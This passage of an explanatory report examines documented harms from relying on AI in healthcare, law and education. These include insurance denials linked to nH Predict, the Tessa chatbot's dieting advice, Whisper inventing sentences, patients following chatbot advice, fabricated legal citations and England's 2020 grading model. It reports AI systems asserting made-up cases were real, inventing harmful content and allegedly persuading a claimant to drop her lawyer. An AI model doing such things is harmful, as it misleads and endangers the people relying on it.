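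The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Other plaintiffs say that patients went without care and got worse or died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites reports of internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's estimate. If that is accurate, staff had little room to depart from the program's estimates, even if a person signed every denial.

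UnitedHealth rejects the central claim. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, quotes a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, as saying that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. According to the court's 2025 opinion, the company denied using nH Predict at all. In 2026 it argued more narrowly that it had not used the tool before July 2019 and that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

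### What outside investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the allegations some indirect support. It drew on more than 280,000 pages from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. A January 2022 presentation described a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital.

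The timing does not prove that software caused the denials. In early 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that a different model had made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed, so some of the extra denials may have been correct. The Senate staff said the figures were troubling whether software or people made the decisions.

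The investigation found clearer signs that another insurer, CVS, knowingly limited approvals to protect profits. When CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it found that approving more requests would threaten profits. In 2022 the company gave lower priority to a plan to require fewer advance approvals, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

All three insurers told the investigators that a human had to make every final denial. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), one from each party, replied that employees may have been under pressure to follow the machine's recommendations. If reviewers were afraid to disagree with the machine, requiring human review would have done little.

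A later report by the federal health department's inspector general, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The contractor naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients or their doctors appealed. The inspector general's summary does not mention nH Predict or AI, so these figures show a problem with naviHealth's decisions but not its cause.

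The inspector general's figures also help to interpret the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter explains that the 90% is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients are said to have appealed. If 10,000 patients were refused care, 20 appealed and 18 won, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would have checked the other 9,980 refusals. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal.

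In the inspector general's data, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of all refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed, or about 17% of the total. The share that was wrong could be much higher, because most refusals were never appealed. Even 17% is a serious problem when patients are waiting in hospital for an answer.

### Where the lawsuit stands

No court has decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as judges must when deciding whether a case can continue. He dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two claims are that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty to deal fairly under them. Both depend on whether the company kept its promise about who would make coverage decisions.

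The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether nH Predict was designed to replace doctors' judgement, what savings the company expected, how its AI review board oversaw the program, and how it evaluated and disciplined care coordinators. The company does not have to disclose the source code. The order left the program's role to be settled later, but these records could help show whether managers knowingly sacrificed patients' care for savings, gradually came to rely on the program, or used it only as a guide.

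The plaintiffs want damages partly for overpayment. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid for a review process they did not receive. On this theory, a member could have a claim without proving that the program's estimate was wrong, because the company had promised that people would make the decisions.

On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block claims over prices filed with a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the later stages. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected members and a trial-ready date of December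 2027, but both dates are now likely to move.

### Task: the Tessa chatbot

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed it to deliver a short programme for preventing eating disorders, using answers that people had written in advance. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, Tessa modestly reduced concerns about weight and shape compared with a waiting list. Tessa's task was limited to delivering that programme, not giving open-ended advice.

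NEDA was meanwhile closing its telephone helpline, which made its chatbot, Tessa, more prominent. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot and published its answers. Tessa suggested that she cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weigh herself every week. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa within days.

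NPR's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023) traced the problem to generative AI that Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added to the chatbot's question-and-answer function. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change, but NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and it would not have agreed.

The screenshots are good evidence that Tessa gave harmful advice, but no published case describes a user who became ill by following it. NEDA said that more than 2,500 people had used the chatbot and that it had not seen such answers before. That is only mildly reassuring, because someone with an eating disorder may welcome advice on losing weight and not complain. The trial could not show that the later version was safe, because the women in it had used an earlier version that could not write its own answers.

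The failure does not show that the original programme was a bad idea. A scripted chatbot can reach people who would never ring a helpline, and this one had better evidence behind it than most. If NEDA could have restored the scripted version and blocked further changes, it might have kept the benefit without the dieting advice.

### Task: Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in 2022. In its documentation, OpenAI recommended against using the model in high-risk settings such as decision-making, where inaccurate text could have serious consequences. Other companies still built medical products on it. The Associated Press reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said* (October 2024) that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla.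 Nabla said it had adapted the model to medical language.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when it transcribes recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Roughly 1% of the transcribed segments contained a whole phrase or sentence that nobody had said. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, perhaps because people with aphasia pause more and Whisper tends to invent text during silences. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or made a false claim about someone. In one case, Whisper made up a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

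A rate of 1% per segment can mean a much higher rate per appointment. If an appointment had 50 segments, each with an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 39% of transcripts would contain some. But the recordings were not of medical appointments, and Nabla had modified the model, so this calculation does not measure how often invented text appeared in its product's transcripts.

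The Associated Press did not identify a patient harmed by an invented sentence, but it did report that Nabla deleted the original recordings for data safety. This protects patients' privacy, but a doctor who doubts a sentence the next day can check it only against memory. There is therefore strong evidence that Whisper invents text but little evidence about harm in hospitals, partly because the recordings needed to find it were deleted.

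Doctors also mishear and forget, so errors in AI transcripts don't show that hospitals should type everything by hand. Earlier speech recognition software made many errors too, though these were often nonsense that a reader would notice.

### User: patients who acted on a chatbot's advice

Developers of general-purpose models tell users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. A patient at home can easily ignore this warning, and nobody is there to check the answer.

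The best-known case appears in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online, and used it for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

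The blood tests and the patient's recovery establish the poisoning beyond doubt, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they do not know what he asked or what warnings he received. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the chatbot may have given a reasonable answer to a different question from the one the man had in mind.

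*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ordinary error. A patient with symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood to the brain that can precede a stroke, delayed going to hospital because he relied on ChatGPT's mistaken assessment. Researchers have looked for this kind of error, called under-triage, in ChatGPT Health using invented patients. The case shows that a real patient may act on such advice, though this one might also have waited if an internet search or a relative had reassured him.

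Both patients used models that OpenAI has long since replaced. A current model would probably warn against eating bromide. It could still give bad advice to someone who leaves out the most important fact, as many people did in the Oxford experiment.

### When doctors stop using AI

AI can also cause harm when it is used within the limits. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues asked whether an approved use of AI could make doctors worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work.

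Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, after which doctors used AI in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

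If AI caused the fall, then in about six of every 100 patients examined without it, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found. They might have come to rely on the marks on the screen and searched less carefully when there were none. Most small adenomas never become cancer, so the share of patients seriously harmed would have been far smaller.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI was the whole cause. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and they had no comparison centres that never introduced it, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. The centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired.

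The results with AI make lost skill alone a less convincing explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Randomised trials have usually found that such systems increase detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been working under worse conditions. But the difference could also be due to chance.

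Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. A change of habit could happen faster and might be easier to reverse. A better test would randomly assign similar centres to introduce AI immediately or a year later, and compare how well their doctors performed without it. Until someone runs that trial, a hospital has reason to monitor how often its doctors find adenomas without AI, but not to withhold a system that finds more of them.

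### Why cases cannot settle whether AI does more harm than good

The case of the man with bromide poisoning shows that a chatbot's answer can contribute to serious illness. But a case report does not count all the people who used the tool, so it cannot be used to tell whether this happens once in 10,000 conversations about diet or once in 100 million.

Cases also leave out the harm that AI prevents. Suppose a chatbot persuades 500 people to go to hospital sooner and 50 to go later than they should. Doctors might publish reports on two of the 50, while most of the 500 would receive ordinary treatment and go home. Anyone who judged the chatbot by the published cases would conclude that it only did harm. The report of the Kenyan infant with a heart defect is a rare exception.

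Much of the harm never appears in a published case. Doctors are more likely to write up a strange poisoning than a cancer that a patient ignored for two months after a chatbot's reassuring answer, though the second may be far more common. Patients may not mention the chatbot, and doctors may not ask. The number of published cases could therefore overstate or understate the harm.

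## What has happened when lawyers and courts relied on unchecked AI?

Lawyers may use AI for research and drafting, but they must check what they file with a court. In the United States, this duty predates ChatGPT. A lawyer who files a document in a federal civil case certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, applied its model ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), the opinion tells lawyers to understand a tool's benefits and risks or consult someone who does, and to review its output carefully to avoid making false statements to a court. Senior lawyers must also set policies for their firm and supervise its staff.

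The American Bar Association lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but judges have been stricter about citations. In 2024 a federal appeals court said that lawyers must read the cases they rely on, and so confirm that the cases exist.

Failures to check AI are much better documented in law than in medicine, because court filings are usually public and the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes in them.

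### From a $5,000 penalty to a suspension

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York. In 2023, lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. ChatGPT had told one of the lawyers that *Varghese* was real. The judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the six judges falsely listed in the brief as authors of the decisions. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had changed their account of how they found the cases.

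As of October 2026, the largest American penalty on record for unchecked AI use came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon. Three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real sources. When the other side objected, a lawyer deleted the fakes but left in the legal arguments they were meant to support, which the court called a "coverup". The court charged $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, or $15,500 in all. In March 2026 it added $94,704 for the other side's legal fees, bringing the total to about $110,000. It also dismissed the claims permanently.

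Large firms make these mistakes too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised for AI errors in a court filing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites errors by prominent firms that month as a sign that the problem persists even among sophisticated users.

On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases before admitting that she had used AI, and the court ordered her to pay $7,500. But the disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and one couple had won $625,000 from her for malpractice in a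 dispute over a roof, so it is unclear from this case whether an otherwise careful lawyer would be suspended for citing four invented cases.

In several of these cases the lawyer's dishonesty made the punishment worse. Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 cases in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* and found that judges often said the simplest way to get a lighter penalty was to admit using AI.

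The famous penalties are also much larger than the typical one. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American decisions involving lawyers' use of made-up AI content. Only 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction such as a reprimand. At least 313, more than half, recorded neither.

### What the counts can show

Those figures come from a database that Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has kept since 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI made up, and a few in which AI use was never confirmed. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported a total of 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November.

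Most of the 1,492 American cases in the database on 12 October 2026 involved people representing themselves (885), while 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers had still risen from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

The count of filings with invented cases can rise because lawyers have become more careless, because more of them use AI, or because courts catch more mistakes. If the number of AI-assisted filings triples while the share with an invented case halves, the number of bad filings still rises by 50%. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the counts can't be converted into an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) adds that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

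The quarterly count now appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases worldwide for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He may be right, but figures for recent quarters tend to grow as he finds older decisions. His total rose by 150 between 12 October and 23 November, and at most 117 of those cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older. Decisions also often come months after the filings they concern, and judges may comment less on fake citations as the novelty wears off.

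Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that American federal courts dealt with 367 cases involving AI errors in 2025. About 633,000 civil cases were pending, so that is about one for every 1,700. This suggests that known failures are rare, but many briefs are never thoroughly checked, and a single case can involve dozens of filings.

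The problem also occurs in the UK. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Days later, The Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article, the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, and two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

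### Why AI invents cases

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume, a series of law reports, a page and a year, so a model can produce a convincing one without looking anything up. The invented name *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* resembles that of a real but unrelated 2008 case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. If a lawyer asks the model whether the case exists, the reply may come from the same kind of prediction, so it is not an independent check.

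In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe five kinds of citation error, one of which is inventing a case. They planted examples in excerpts from real briefs written before ChatGPT and tested whether GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, could find them.

| Error | What someone needs in order to find it | Share GPT-5 found |
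|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A list of real cases | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | A list of real cases | 97% |
| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the decision | 83% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text, and some legal judgement | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18% |

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave them out, but it found more than ten citation mistakes that the people who wrote the briefs had missed. Software like this makes invented cases easy to catch, so the number of known failures can rise even as the actual number falls.

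A real case that does not support the claim is more dangerous than an invented one, because anyone who looks it up will find that it exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether the cited authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of a case. Courts already see such errors. In February, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

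### How often do current tools get it wrong?

Specialist legal research tools search a database of real law and give the model the passages they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes the model less likely to invent a case entirely, but the search can miss the most important decision, and the model can misread the passages it receives. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. Such a tool might reply that the courts are split and cite a real case that does not support that claim.

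In the best-known estimate, Magesh and colleagues found that specialist legal tools available in 2024 gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. That estimate should no longer guide decisions. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin calls the study very good but outdated, and says that both specialist and general tools are now much better. He adds that it is foolish to claim they never invent anything.

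Newer tests give mixed results. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the error rate later rose, reaching 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a draft with ten citations would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one false citation, if the errors were independent. Newer models also cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

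This seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that better models explain the falling number of cases. Both could be right if lawyers mostly pay for stronger models while people representing themselves use free ones. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.1, so the 6.57% figure may be out of date even for the free version.

Lawyers also make mistakes without AI. In October 2025 Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three specialist legal AI products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions about American law. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained nothing incorrect. According to Xira, the lawyers averaged 71% accuracy, ChatGPT 80%, and the specialist products between 79% and 81%. The test did not include the Westlaw or LexisNexis tools.

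A firm that banned AI research because of the court cases alone might therefore give its clients worse answers. But about one in five AI answers contained a mistake, and a lawyer who has read the relevant case law can usually explain where their answer came from. Invented citations were also extremely rare before generative AI. The results support having AI find an answer and a lawyer check it, though Vals AI did not test that combination.

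It is also unclear which tools cause the failures in court. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) attributes the reported incidents largely to consumer chatbots. But by Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may come up most often simply because more people use it.

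One of the specialist products was CoCounsel, from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. A court-appointed defence lawyer in *United States v. Farris* used it to draft two briefs, which contained three invented quotations and misstated two cases. All the cited cases existed, so searching for their names would not have revealed the errors. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to pay him for the appeal, although it credited him for answering promptly and candidly.

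### How lawyers explain their mistakes

In September 2025 the news site 404 Media published the explanations of 18 lawyers whom courts had caught relying on unchecked AI. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) summarises these explanations, which included heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives, and trust in colleagues or assistants who had not checked the work. The lawyers also worked in an industry under great pressure to use AI.

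Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases and found that 90% of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and that half were solo practices. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to catch mistakes. But small practices make up most of the American profession, so these figures do not show that their lawyers make such mistakes more often than other lawyers.

Some lawyers blamed the companies that sold them the software. LexisNexis once advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". According to Charlotin's article on LLRX, one lawyer told a court they had relied on that assurance, and the court fined them $3,500. LexisNexis later changed "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy" in the page's title. The excuse has some merit, because a busy lawyer cannot test a research tool on thousands of questions. But even LexisNexis's original promise covered only the linked citations, not everything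 in an answer.

Other lawyers have used a second AI system to check the first one's work instead of reading it themselves. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer had ChatGPT "enhance" his drafts and then ran them through other AI tools to look for errors. He admitted that he had not read the edited drafts before filing them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were false. This is an extreme form of automation bias, since he had entirely replaced his own check with AI.

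A lawyer who delegates work may sign a filing without knowing that AI was used to prepare it. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes a Utah petition that an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT for. Neither of the two lawyers responsible had reviewed the petition, and their firm had no policy on AI. Lawyers have always relied on assistants' research, but an assistant who looked up cases by hand was unlikely to cite one that did not exist.

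All these explanations came from people whose reputation or licence was at risk, so they had good reason to present themselves as overworked or misled. The pressures are probably real, but many lawyers under the same pressures do read their briefs, and nobody has compared the two groups.

### Who else failed to check

A false citation usually has to get past several people before it does any harm. American courts often require a lawyer from another state to work with a local lawyer, who is supposed to know the court's rules and take some responsibility. In *Couvrette*, the local lawyer had not participated meaningfully in the case, and the court ordered that lawyer to pay 15% of the other side's fees, more than $14,000.

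In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, outside lawyers on both sides filed AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases. In June 2026 the court fined them and barred them from appearing in the district for two years. It also removed both local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each, because they had not reviewed the filings.

Judges increasingly expect lawyers to notice fakes in the other side's filings. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* (2026) reports that the court in *Noland* refused to award the winning side its legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not pointed out their opponent's false quotations. A Minnesota judge wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, called it a "slippery slope" to punish lawyers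 whose own filings are accurate. His concern is reasonable, because clients then have to pay for checking the other side's work, but a lawyer who answers an argument without reading the case behind it is not doing the job well.

Judges have also missed invented cases. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court cancelled an order that seemed to rely on such cases. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the order as apparently the first known ruling in favour of someone who had used them. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed a judgment in a case that Charlotin lists under both a lawyer and a judge.

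Judges and their staff also use AI. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including false quotations. They later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

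Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, found only eight American entries involving judges for January 2025 through July 2026. But a ruling takes effect as soon as the judge issues it, and correcting it may require an appeal that the losing side cannot afford.

A fake case can also get into the databases that people use to check citations. The judge in *Mata* attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his order as an example. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis added the decision's full text and linked the citations in it, some of which were also fake. The companies removed the text within days and now put warnings on rulings that discuss fake citations.

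### What clients lost

Clients can lose their case because of a document they never saw. In a California dispute over shared custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other party was Joan Pablo Torres Campos, whose lawyer did not notice and put the same cases into a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. Torres appealed, and the appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on the fake cases. But it held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had written the order.

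In March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in a divorce case after finding 20 problematic authorities in the brief, four of them fictitious. The lawyer denied using AI, and the court did not decide whether he had. In other cases, judges have struck out faulty briefs, which can leave a client without an answer to the other side's arguments.

Some courts try not to punish the client for the lawyer's mistake. The federal judge in the Ohio case declined to hold the lawyer's client in contempt, and an Oregon appeals court let a lawyer file a corrected brief after ordering him to pay $10,000. This seems fairer when the client had no part in the mistake, but the other side still has to pay its lawyers to search for cases that do not exist, unless the court orders the lawyer at fault to cover the cost.

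A client can also sue the lawyer for malpractice, but usually has to show that the case would have gone better without the mistake. Even a client who wins may not be able to collect the money. By March 2026, the suspended Ohio lawyer had paid none of her court-ordered penalties and owed more than $647,000 in all.

### People who cannot afford a lawyer

People who represent themselves account for the most cases in the database and have the fewest ways to avoid these errors. Most Americans cannot afford a lawyer, according to Pfefferkorn, and those who use free AI tools instead often cannot check the results. Many court decisions are available only through expensive subscriptions to Westlaw or Lexis, and some are hard to find even there. In Canada, by contrast, the free database CanLII holds most decisions, so a judge can more reasonably expect anyone to look up a case before citing it.

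*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that people without legal training may describe their problem in everyday terms and start from a mistaken idea of the law. A chatbot may then accept the mistake and build an argument on it. In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, people similarly left out facts that the model needed. The Vals AI test used clear questions of the kind that lawyers ask, so it provides little evidence about how AI performs for people without legal training.

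Courts usually treat people who represent themselves more leniently than they treat lawyers. In a sample of entries from May 2026, most self-represented people received a warning, an admonishment or no recorded penalty, and a few had to pay between $100 and $1,000. But a Florida court barred one person from filing anything further without a lawyer. Under such an order, someone who can't afford a lawyer may lose access to the court altogether.

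Unchecked AI can also harm the opposing party. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a rise in AI-assisted lawsuits by people without lawyers, which companies have to pay to answer. Answering a filing can cost thousands of dollars, even if it cost nothing to write. One insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled. Some of the AI-assisted lawsuits, though, may be justified claims that people could not have brought before.

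Charlotin, who has seen more of these failures than almost anyone, still thinks AI has improved access to justice, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a New York appeals court also recognised AI's value for access to justice and saving costs in a case with 23 fake citations, but fined the lawyer $5,000 for the false material.

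These are informed opinions, not measurements. The database records a tenant who cites a fake case, but not one who learns from a chatbot that she has five days to respond to an eviction notice and responds in time. To find out whether AI helps on balance, researchers would need to compare outcomes for similar people with and without it, including those who would give up without it.

Until then, the strongest case is for uses that do not depend on citations. A chatbot can explain a court letter, put events in order or help someone prepare questions for a free legal clinic, and the person can check much of the result against the letter or their own memory. New York legislators have considered a bill that would bar AI tools from giving any legal advice. The ban would prevent some bad filings, but if it covered explanations of a person's own situation, it could also take away the only help some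 people have.

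## What has happened when schools, universities and exam bodies relied on AI?

In court, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes in a filing, but a student with a wrong mark has no such opponent and usually has to ask the institution that made the mistake to correct it. The harm can also take months to appear. A student given a wrong grade in August may lose a university place in September, and a pupil who learned little from a chatbot may find out only in the exam. EU law lists several educational uses of AI as high-risk, and some developers require human review of exam marking, but most of the cases below arose before such rules applied or were not covered by them.

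### England's 2020 exam algorithm

The best-known failure predates today's AI. In March 2020, because of COVID-19, the government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A-levels, which decide most university places. According to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, from the exam regulator Ofqual, students would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved had they sat the exams.

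Teachers sent in a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual expected many of the grades to be generous, so for most A-level classes it used only the ranking. A statistical model, which followed a fixed formula and did not learn, worked out what share of a school's students should get each grade in a subject:

*C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade. *q* is the share of this year's students expected to get it, judging by their earlier exam results, and *p* is the same figure for the recent students. *r* is the share of this year's students whose earlier results were available.

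Suppose that 8% of a school's recent chemistry students got an A. Based on their earlier results, 12% of those students would have been expected to get one, compared with 15% of this year's class. If everyone's earlier results are available, the model gives the school 8 + 15 − 12 = 11% As, or three in a class of 27. Leaving aside later adjustments to keep national results steady, those As go to the three students the teacher ranked highest, and the fourth doesn't get one, however good her work. If nobody at the school had recently earned the top grade, its best student in years could get it only if her class as a whole had stronger earlier results than the recent students.

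Ofqual treated schools with few entries in a subject differently, because past results are a poor predictor of grades for a handful of students. Students in classes of five or fewer received their teachers' grades, and those in slightly larger classes received a blend of teachers' grades and statistical predictions. This was statistically sensible, but private schools have more small classes, so they benefited more from teachers' generous grading. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at further education and sixth-form colleges.

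A week before results day, Ofqual (2020) told a parliamentary committee that national results would be similar to 2019's, with an average rise of about 2% at A-level. The national forecast was right, but almost 40% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. A model can match the national distribution and still give many students the wrong grade. In 2020 nobody could check individual grades, because the students had sat no exam.

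Students had few ways to object. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* described a film and factsheet about the model, but Ofqual withheld the model's precise details until results days. Under the original rules, students could not appeal directly, and their schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as the use of wrong data. Many universities would have filled their places before an appeal was over.

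The government withdrew the calculated A-level grades on 17 August, four days after publishing them. Students had protested, lawyers were preparing challenges, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students kept the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Universities had to find room for students they had just turned away.

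There was a good case for some standardisation, because without it students with cautious teachers lost out to equally good students with generous ones. The final grades had this fault. But Ofqual's model made a student's grade depend heavily on how other students at the same school had done in earlier years, which the student could not change. A quick appeal based on the student's own work might have corrected the worst cases.

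### Automated essay scoring

Newer systems score the student's own work, but they can still score it wrongly. In 2025 an AI system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in MCAS, the statewide tests in Massachusetts, according to *Boston.com*'s *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state blamed a temporary technical problem and said it affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

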